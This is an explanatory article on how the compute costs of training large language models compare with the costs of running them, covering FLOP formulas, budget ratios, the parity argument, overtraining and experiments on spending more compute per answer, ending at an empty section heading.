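# The changing cost ratio between training and running AI models

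## What counts as training cost and what counts as running cost

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts the parameters until its predictions improve. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, while the cost of inference grows with every use. The balance between the two also matters for law and safety, because some laws apply to a model only if its training exceeds a set amount of computing, and the price of running a model limits who can use any dangerous abilities it has.

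Training and running costs both pay for compute, the calculations that AI chips perform. Researchers usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, while the firms that buy it count chip-hours or dollars. Models take in and produce text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word in OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much compute the industry has and uses.

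Ostrovsky (2026) puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a single chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴ in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A trillion replies therefore take about as much computing as the training run did. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so a trillion replies is only about a thousand per user.

### One model from pre-training to release

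Few developers publish a full account of how they made a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, did so for a 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Making the model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

Most of that time went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It processed 5.5 trillion tokens in 9.5 days on half the cluster and another 35 days on all of it. It then trained for a day and a half on text rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and for a day on long documents. The remaining nine days or so went to post-training, which turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. The model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another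 model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million.

The lab then published the parameters, which makes Olmo 3 an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run at their own expense. A company that keeps its model private and sells access pays for both training and running it, and for such a company a figure like $2.75 million is far below the full cost of making a model. Ettinger and colleagues note that their total leaves out substantial changes to the recipe and new research ideas. Commercial developers try many of these, at various sizes, before they commit to a long run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that a developer wants to know the algorithm is right before placing the large bet.

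Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, distinguish the final training run from R&D compute. The final training run is the pre-training and post-training that produce the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, unreleased models and the generation of training data. Final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute at each of the three companies they examined. The two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, though it probably used more on GPT-5 when experiments are included.

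Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes so that another can train on it, is harder to classify. Olmo 3's post-training used a good deal of it, including long worked solutions. The chips that generate this text are doing inference, just as they would for a customer, but developers budget for it as R&D because its purpose is training. The attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning are also inference done for training, and under the definition above they count as part of the final training run.

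Developers also use their own models internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI tools as a routine part of writing training code, designing hardware and generating training data. When an engineer has a model write training code, the developer incurs an inference cost that supports R&D. Having the same model draft a sales contract neither helps make a model nor serves a user, and published accounts rarely show where such use was counted.

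### Counting the operations

Most of the work inside a model consists of multiplying a parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so passing one token forward through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP. Inference needs nothing more. In training, the computer must also go backwards through the model after each prediction to find out which way every parameter should move. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight coding model, explains, it computes corrections both for the parameters and for the signals that reach them. Two plus four makes six:

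training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) sets out this count, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same reasoning to calculate how much compute its models took to train. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) adds training compute and running compute to get a model's lifetime total.

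The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). For such a model, the training formula also uses the number of active parameters.

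Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the compute used to run it equals the compute used to train it after 45 trillion tokens. The parameter count cancels out, so a model of any size reaches this point once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

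How soon that happens depends on traffic. At 100 billion tokens a day, it takes 450 days, and the model may well be obsolete by then. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from that volume, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for his whole company. At 10 trillion tokens a day, it takes four and a half days. According to Epoch AI, Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, or over 100 trillion a day, though that total covers an unknown mix of models and very likely includes tokens read as well as written. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If all of those had gone through the model in the example, employee use alone would have matched its training in about three weeks.

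Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues give the computation for this step in a forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. A standard model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the ratio of omitted to counted computation is context length ÷ (12 × width). Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens and could safely ignore the omitted part. With a width of 8,192, however, a text of 98,000 tokens doubles the computation. The effect also appears in measured chip time. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a small model of 259 million parameters took 27.9 chip-hours to pre-train on 512-token stretches and 83.4 on stretches of 32,000.

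This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. This material accumulates, and the model processes it repeatedly. Epoch AI treats 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens as representative of coding agents, compared with 8,000 for general use, and notes that long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand.

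Inference scaling, which means improving a model's results by letting it use more compute on each task, also increases the number of tokens. The model might reason at length before it answers, for example, or make many attempts. If a 500-token answer comes with 9,500 tokens of reasoning, the model writes twenty times as much, but the pre-training cost doesn't change. The Olmo team made two versions of one pre-trained model. Think writes out its reasoning, while Instruct skips it because the team judged that efficiency matters more in everyday chat.

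Distillation reduces the other number in the formula, the parameter count. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower one so that it gives similar answers at lower running cost. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, and the developer trains an existing 10-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the answers takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the extra training takes 6 × 10²², so inference accounts for more than three quarters of the compute used to train the small model this way. The small model then needs a tenth of the compute per token. If customers are content with it, it has saved more compute than the distillation used after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

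### Three ratios, one firm

The break-even example uses the per-model ratio, which is the cost of a model's final training run divided by the cost of running that model over its life. In the example, this ratio falls to 1 at 45 trillion tokens and keeps falling after that. Company accounts are suited to calculating the annual budget ratio, which is a developer's R&D compute in a year divided by its compute for serving users in that year. Records of chips and data centres help estimate the industry ratio, which compares the share of all AI computing capacity used for training and research with the share used for inference.

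People quote all of these as "training versus inference", but they can differ even for a single firm. Here is a year of compute spending for an invented firm.

| Use of compute | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Final training run of the flagship model | 0.6 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 3.6 |
| Running models to write synthetic data and research code | 1.8 |
| Serving the flagship to users | 3.0 |
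| Serving older models to users | 1.0 |

If the flagship stays on sale for just this year, its per-model ratio is 0.6 to 3.0, or 0.2, meaning it cost five times as much to run as to train. The firm's annual budget ratio is 6.0 to 4.0, or 1.5, and by that measure the firm is mainly a research operation. But an analyst could reasonably count the $1.8 billion for synthetic data and research code as inference, because the chips were running trained models. The same spending would then split 4.2 to 5.8, lowering the ratio to 0.72.

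Suppose a cloud company hosts the firm's models for its own customers, spends $6 billion on inference and trains nothing. If these two companies were the entire industry, and spending tracked capacity, training and research would take 37.5% of the industry's capacity. Actual hosting arrangements make this accounting harder. Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to run its models, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the choice of what to include could change its figures for these developers' compute by around 10–25%.

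Timing also makes the annual ratio harder to interpret, because in any year a firm serves models it has already trained, while much of its research is for models it has yet to release. A firm that doubles its research spending every year can look training-heavy for as long as that growth lasts, even if each of its models eventually costs far more to run than it did to train. Denain and Wu partly allow for the delay by matching a period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

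### Why dollars and FLOP give different answers

The invented budget is in dollars and the break-even example is in FLOP. Nobody can carry a ratio straight from one to the other, because chips spend much of their time waiting, and they wait more in some kinds of work. Utilisation is the number of operations a chip performs as a share of what it could perform at full speed. Denain and Wu convert with this formula:

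cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation. Their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, so that estimate is far from settled. On a chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at $2 an hour, the example's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $20 million at 25% utilisation and about $51 million at 10%.

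The pre-training range looks reasonable beside the Olmo 3 record. By the formula, training 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 30% of the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP the H100s could have performed in the days they spent on it, including crashes and restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, gives measured figures of 21% for pre-training and 8% for the mid-training that followed. As a result, mid-training took nearly 5% of the project's chip-hours but only about 2% of its FLOP.

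Text generation is slow work for a chip because of memory. In pre-training the whole text is there from the start and the chip can process all its tokens in parallel, as ACM Queue explains. In generation each token depends on the one before, and for every new token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, reduces the simplest case to two times, of which the longer one decides the speed:

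time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × N ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × N × batch size ÷ FLOP per second)

The batch size is the number of requests that the chip handles together. With a batch of one, fetching the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic, and most of the chip sits idle. Larger batches spread each fetch over more users, so the cost per token falls until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Past that point, users wait longer and the operator saves nothing. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, fetching all the parameters moves 500 gigabytes and takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack can fetch less for a few users, who need only some of the model's experts, but from about a hundred users on it has to fetch practically all of them. Larger batches keep lowering the cost per token up to about 870 simultaneous users with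 8,000-token prompts, but only up to about 130 with 25,000-token prompts, the kind that agents send.

A token that an agent reads costs less in dollars than one it writes, even where the FLOP are the same, because a model can process a prompt in parallel, much as in pre-training. Sardana and colleagues put utilisation for prompts near training levels, which they cited as 40–60%, while their figures for generation were as low as 1%. Those numbers are old, but the direction is clear enough. Operators also save money by storing parameters in fewer bits when they run a model, which makes each operation cheaper.

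Experiments also waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so they make up a larger share of a budget than of a count of operations. If the example model trains at 25% utilisation and runs at 10%, on the same chips at the same price, its running cost in dollars exceeds its training cost after 18 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. With the fiftyfold gap in utilisation that Sardana and colleagues used for generated text, this would happen after less than 1 trillion tokens.

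## What theory predicts about the balance

The break-even point of 45 trillion tokens is for a given model and amount of traffic. A developer planning a new model can often get the same quality of answer either by training more and using less compute per answer, or by training less and using more. If developers choose the mix that minimizes their total cost, theory can predict how training and running costs should compare. The best-known prediction is that they should be roughly equal.

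Epoch AI started from two amounts of compute that were about equal for no obvious reason: a year of inference at OpenAI's rate of 100 billion tokens a day, and training a model on 10 trillion tokens, which was typical at the time.

### The parity argument

Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the total compute used to run it over its life. Suppose performance depends on Tᵃ × Iᵇ, where a and b measure how strongly performance responds to T and I. The developer wants to minimize T + I while keeping Tᵃ × Iᵇ fixed.

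If it raises T by 1%, it can cut I by about a/b per cent without losing performance. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and the saving on inference is 0.01 × (a/b) × I. More training pays for itself as long as the saving is larger, and less training is better when the cost is larger. The total is therefore lowest where the two are equal:

T = (a/b) × I, or T/I = a/b

The best ratio doesn't depend on the volume of use. Suppose the model gives n answers and spends i on each, so that I = n × i. Quality depends on T and i, so to keep it constant the developer must hold Tᵃ × iᵇ fixed, which equals Tᵃ × Iᵇ divided by nᵇ. For any given n the divisor is constant, so the best ratio stays the same. Heavier use therefore raises both costs by the same factor. If a equals b, a hundredfold increase in use requires ten times as much training and ten times as much total inference, with a tenth as much inference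 per answer.

The fraction a/b is the exchange rate between training and inference, the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference that a developer saves for each extra order of magnitude of training. In Epoch AI's worked example, the rate is 2 and the developer has 300 zettaFLOP, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The best split is 200 for training and 100 for inference. Raising training by a tenth of an order of magnitude, to 252, cuts inference by two tenths, to 63, and the total rises to 315. Lowering training by the same factor, to 159, raises inference to 158, for a total of 317. A developer that split its compute evenly, 150 and 150, could get the same performance with about 283 in total.

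That last figure also shows that total cost changes little near the optimum, since the even split costs only 6% more than the best one. At an exchange rate of 1, a developer whose training and inference costs differ by a factor of two also pays 6% more than it needs to. The excess is 74% for a factor of ten, and a developer with a hundredfold difference pays five times the minimum. The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt a hundredfold imbalance but hardly any to doubt a twofold one. Epoch AI concluded only that neither cost should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more.

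The same ratio results if the developer has a fixed amount of compute and wants to maximize useful output. In its later work on training a model once and deploying many copies, Epoch AI assumes output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, with c around 1 but quite uncertain. Doubling the number of copies doubles output, and more training makes each copy more productive. Output is highest when T/I = c. If c is 1, raising training's share of compute from 50% to 70% lowers output by 16%.

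Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a looser version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that returns to training are logarithmic, so each extra dollar buys less improvement, and a company is eventually better off spending on serving customers or hiring engineers. He used 50% as an illustrative figure for training's share but committed only to "not 5%, not 95%".

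The derivation works equally well in dollars, which firms try to save. But if inference costs more per operation, equal spending no longer means equal FLOP. At the utilisation rates used earlier, 25% for training and 10% for inference, a firm that splits its money evenly performs 2.5 times as many operations in training. Epoch AI cautions that tighter memory limits make inference more expensive and push the FLOP ratio towards training, while falling chip prices push it towards inference, because most inference happens later.

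### Measured exchange rates

Parity depends on an exchange rate near 1 between training and inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated this rate for several techniques. Two of them are overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be best if training were the only cost, and pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. The others include tree search, in which a game-playing program explores possible continuations before it moves, and repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a check picks out a good one. Checking can be cheap, as when a program tests code automatically, or expensive.

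The table gives the ranges in orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI later tabulated them, and the T/I that the parity formula implies for each.

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Effect of larger scale on the range | Implied T/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | None | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Vanishes near perfect performance | 1 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Grows slightly | about 1 |
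| Repeated sampling, cheap check | 3 | 6 | Grows | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive check | 1 | 1.45 | None | 1.5 |

Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't estimate a rate for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. They expected combinations of techniques to extend the trade-off to two or three orders of magnitude in total. The implied ratios would put training at between 37% and 67% of total compute, which is why Epoch AI felt confident predicting rough parity. However, these ratios are averages over each full range, and a developer deciding whether to train slightly more needs the rate at its current point in the range.

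*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off earlier, in the board game Hex, by training about 200 small neural networks and letting them search different numbers of positions before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search, down to the minimum of one position, an exchange rate of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. Jones had thought of compute at playing time as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

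The newest estimate covers reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, the less-trained group needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed 111,300. The paper puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute was probably less than fourteenfold, because less-trained models are usually smaller and use less compute per token. Either 1.2 or 1.4 is close enough to 1 for the parity argument, though the models differed in many ways besides their training compute.

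### Smaller models trained for longer

Overtraining deserves a closer look because developers use it so widely and because its exchange rate can be calculated. The baseline is the Chinchilla rule, named after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022. They fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the model's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset are. For a fixed amount of training compute, loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called the Chinchilla optimum. Training beyond the Chinchilla optimum means using more tokens per parameter. For example, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

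Hoffmann and colleagues left out the cost of using the model. Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round: they fixed the loss and looked for the size and training length that minimise training and inference compute together. Their equations have no general solution on paper, so they solved them numerically, but the condition for the optimum is simple:

(αA/Nᵅ) ÷ (βB/Dᵝ) = 1 + I/T

The left side compares the drop in loss from making the model 1% larger with the drop from using 1% more data. If nobody will use the model, I is zero and the two gains are equal, as in the Chinchilla rule. Expected use raises the right side, so the developer should choose a smaller model and train it on more data.

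A developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead. If the expected use is 10 trillion tokens, replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times the data can save 28%.

With the coefficients that Sardana and colleagues used, the condition gives the following optima. Each row keeps the same loss, and the first four columns are relative to the Chinchilla-optimal model with that loss.

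| Tokens of use ÷ Chinchilla training tokens | Model size | Training data | Training compute | T/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 1.5× | 1.04× | 4 |
| 11 | 39% | 3.8× | 1.5× | 1 |
| 470 | 18% | 39× | 7.2× | 0.25 |

Here the volume of use does affect the ratio. Making the model 29% smaller takes only 4% more training compute, but each further reduction adds more. When use rises about fortyfold, from the second row to the third, the ratio falls by a factor of four. Under the parity argument it would not change, and if the developer never adjusted its model, it would fall fortyfold.

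The last row probably overstates the benefit of overtraining. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. Loss kept falling even at that ratio, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts.

They also repeated the calculation in dollars. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one, because chips use so little of their arithmetic capacity while generating text. Developers therefore have a financial reason to shrink models at much lower levels of use than FLOP counts alone would suggest. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum is in fact falling by about 42% a year.

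### Scaling laws with repeated attempts

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model answers each request once. Newer work lets the developer also choose how many attempts the model makes. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

This version of loss depends on the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Under a fixed inference budget, k equals the budget divided by 2N, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

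Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. The best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla rule. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The same budget covered about 27 attempts by the small model and about two by the large one. The advantage of overtraining persisted after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

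The table of exchange rates includes overtraining, which adds training compute to save inference compute, and repeated sampling, which does the reverse. Roberts and colleagues found that the two work well together, because a small model needs little compute for each attempt. But they set the training and inference budgets separately, so a developer must decide how to divide its total budget before it can use their law.

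Counting success if any attempt is right is also misleading. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that a user receives one answer, so the other attempts help only if the system can pick out the right one. Studies often leave out the cost of building the component that picks the answer, or use an answer key that no deployed system has. Where reliable checks are missing, these scores overstate the value of extra inference, and the best ratio moves towards training. The correction is much smaller for code with good tests or formal proofs.

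The exchange rate may also change as training proceeds. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which some problems are inherently harder than others. The failure rate after k attempts falls roughly as k to the power −β. With little training, β is small and extra attempts reduce failures slowly. More training data raises β until it reaches a ceiling set by the mix of easy and hard problems. Levi's rule is to spend on training until β is close to its ceiling, and on attempts after that. A developer following this rule would have a high T/I on a small budget, and T/I would fall as the budget grew. Levi's theory covers only the last layer of a network and assumes that attempts are checked perfectly, so it is better evidence that the rate can vary than of where the turning point lies for a large language model.

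Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from running a model, because the model generates many attempts during training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law for dividing a training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Under this law, pre-training is the better use of a small budget, and reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the budget grows. The experiments cover only a limited range of compute, but if the law holds at larger scales, more of what developers count as training will consist of running models, and firms will need similar chips for both training and deployment.

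### Testing the assumptions

The parity argument assumes that the developer knows future demand, that it can trade training for inference smoothly, and that experiments cost nothing. None of these assumptions is true, and they don't all bias the predicted ratio in the same direction.

A developer chooses T before it knows how many people will use the model. If use is twice the forecast, the inference bill doubles while the training cost stays the same, so T/I is half of what the developer planned. If use falls short of the forecast, the ratio is higher than planned. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the best T in the simple model, which depends only on average expected use. But if a few models become very popular and most do not, the typical model will have a ratio above the prediction, and the popular ones will have ratios well below it.

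Chip purchases produce the same pattern within a firm. Amodei told Patel that a company commits to data centres in advance, and the split between research and serving customers then depends on demand. Researchers get more chips than planned if demand is lower than the company expected, and fewer if it is higher. In his account, profit is largely a sign that a firm underestimated demand.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop improving beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training reach higher scores at any token budget. Below a certain amount of training, extra inference can't compensate for the lack of it. Each answer presumably also requires some minimum amount of compute, however much the model has been trained.

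With such limits, the balance again depends on the volume of use. Suppose the exchange rate is 1 but holds only over a hundredfold range of training compute. Parity then holds over a 10,000-fold range of use, because each hundredfold increase in use requires only a tenfold increase in training. Past the top of the range, more training no longer reduces the compute needed per answer, and every further tenfold increase in use cuts T/I by a factor of ten. For a model with very little use, the minimum amount of training outweighs inference. A free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to reach the upper limit than a specialist model for a few laboratories. Epoch AI considered running out of trade-offs the most plausible way for its prediction to fail, but noted that researchers might find new ones.

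The effect of experiments depends on which ratio one calculates. Suppose the rate is 1 and every dollar spent on a final run brings three dollars of experiments with it, in line with the shares that Denain and Wu found. Training then costs four times as much as the final run alone, and the developer should balance that total against inference. The per-model ratio falls to 0.25 and the annual budget ratio stays at 1. If the experiments instead cost the same whatever the size of the final run, they don't affect the best T/I for the model, so the per-model ratio stays at 1. With the same three dollars of experiments, the annual budget ratio rises to 4. Real experiments probably fall between these two cases, since developers test some ideas at close to full scale and many on small models.

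Growth can separate the two ratios further. Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train one year and $1 billion to run the next, while the company is spending $10 billion to train its successor. The per-model ratio is 1, but the annual budget ratio is 10. High profit margins can sustain this spending. The chip analyst Dylan Patel described in 2026 how a laboratory could turn $10 of inference capacity into $50 of revenue and put the profit into training. The parity argument is about the cheapest way to reach a given quality, so it doesn't determine how much quality a firm will pay for when it is racing its competitors.

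Defenders of parity can reply that firms choose again with every release. A company that underestimated demand can make its next model smaller, train it for longer or shorten its reasoning, and it can make some of these changes before the next release. It also only needs a trade-off that holds near its current position, not across many orders of magnitude. This reply works well if forecasts are too high one year and too low the next, but less well if demand keeps exceeding them, because each new model will then also get more use than its developer planned for. Choosing again also doesn't help a firm that has run out of ways to make answers cheaper, or remove the cost of its experiments.

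## Experiments on spending more at run time

Researchers measure the benefit of inference scaling by holding a model fixed, raising the compute it can use on each task and recording the score. In most experiments, the score rises steadily as the compute multiplies, then levels off. Where it levels off depends on the task, the model's training and how well the system can tell right answers from wrong ones.

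### The experiments of 2024

OpenAI drew wide attention to the idea in September 2024 with o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and for answering in another. In both charts, accuracy rose smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor.

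With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 exam. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and letting a trained scoring model choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gain was much smaller on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where using 64 attempts instead of one raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On some language tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early version, to the older GPT-4o.

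*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), released a month before o1, studied more closely how a model should use extra compute. The researchers gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models 500 competition mathematics questions and up to 256 attempts at each. The model could make its attempts independently, revise its earlier answers, or search step by step with a second model scoring each step. The researchers sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries.

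Revision worked best on easy questions. Harder ones needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts, or a guided search, and no method helped much on the hardest level. Snell and colleagues could beat plain independent sampling by choosing the method to suit the difficulty, using as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. That comparison excludes the compute used to measure difficulty, which in their set-up was far more than the compute used to answer the questions.

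On easy questions, accuracy under guided search fell as the budget grew, because the search increasingly turned up solutions that the scoring model overrated. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to pick the best answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last.

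Snell and colleagues then compared extra attempts with extra training. Their alternative was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text, that answered each question once. Let X be the compute for pre-training the small model and Y the compute for running it over its life with one attempt per question. A model M times as large costs M × (X + Y). For the same total, the small model can multiply its running compute by

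M + (M − 1) × X/Y

Since training takes three times as much compute per token as running, X/Y is three times the number of pre-training tokens divided by the number of tokens in use. With M at 14, the three levels of use in the experiment give these allowances:

| Tokens of use ÷ pre-training tokens | Running compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times its usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
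| 22 | 16 times |

At the lowest level of use, the small model with extra attempts generally beat the large one on easy and medium questions. At the highest level, it did so only on easy questions. The small model needs its extra attempts for every question, so heavier use favours putting compute into training, as in the parity argument. On the hardest questions, the larger model was better almost regardless of use. Snell and colleagues concluded that compute for training and compute for answering are not interchangeable one for one.

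### Finding a right answer and recognising it

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They also tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, with up to 250 attempts per problem. They mainly measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

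Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

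Raising coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, takes many attempts because problems differ in difficulty. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching 63% takes 1,000 attempts. If a test has about as many problems with chances between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, each tenfold increase in attempts solves a similar number of new problems, and coverage rises in a roughly straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

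Picking out a correct attempt proved much harder than generating one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the answer by majority vote, by a scoring model, and by a vote weighted by the scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 attempts, the methods still failed to select a correct answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved at least once.

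The accuracy of majority voting levels off because more votes only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong one 20% of the time, a vote over a thousand attempts will almost always select the wrong one. Using a fallible checker to select answers has a related weakness. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. Raising the number of attempts to a million doesn't improve that percentage.

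Tasks with reliable automatic checks therefore gain most from repeated attempts. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so one correct proof in 10,000 attempts is enough. OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, shows the value of checking for a single model. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points when it could submit 50 solutions per problem and chose them carefully, whereas 50 chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the contest's grading did the checking, and the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

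Software tests are less dependable than proof checkers. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could give different results on the same code. In 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, some solutions known to be correct failed the tests. Removing the unreliable SWE-bench problems made little difference to the overall result. Still, the experiment used the same tests to select the successful repair and to grade it, and a programmer facing a new fault may not already have such good tests. Essays and business plans have no comparable test.

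### What equal steps cost on a logarithmic axis

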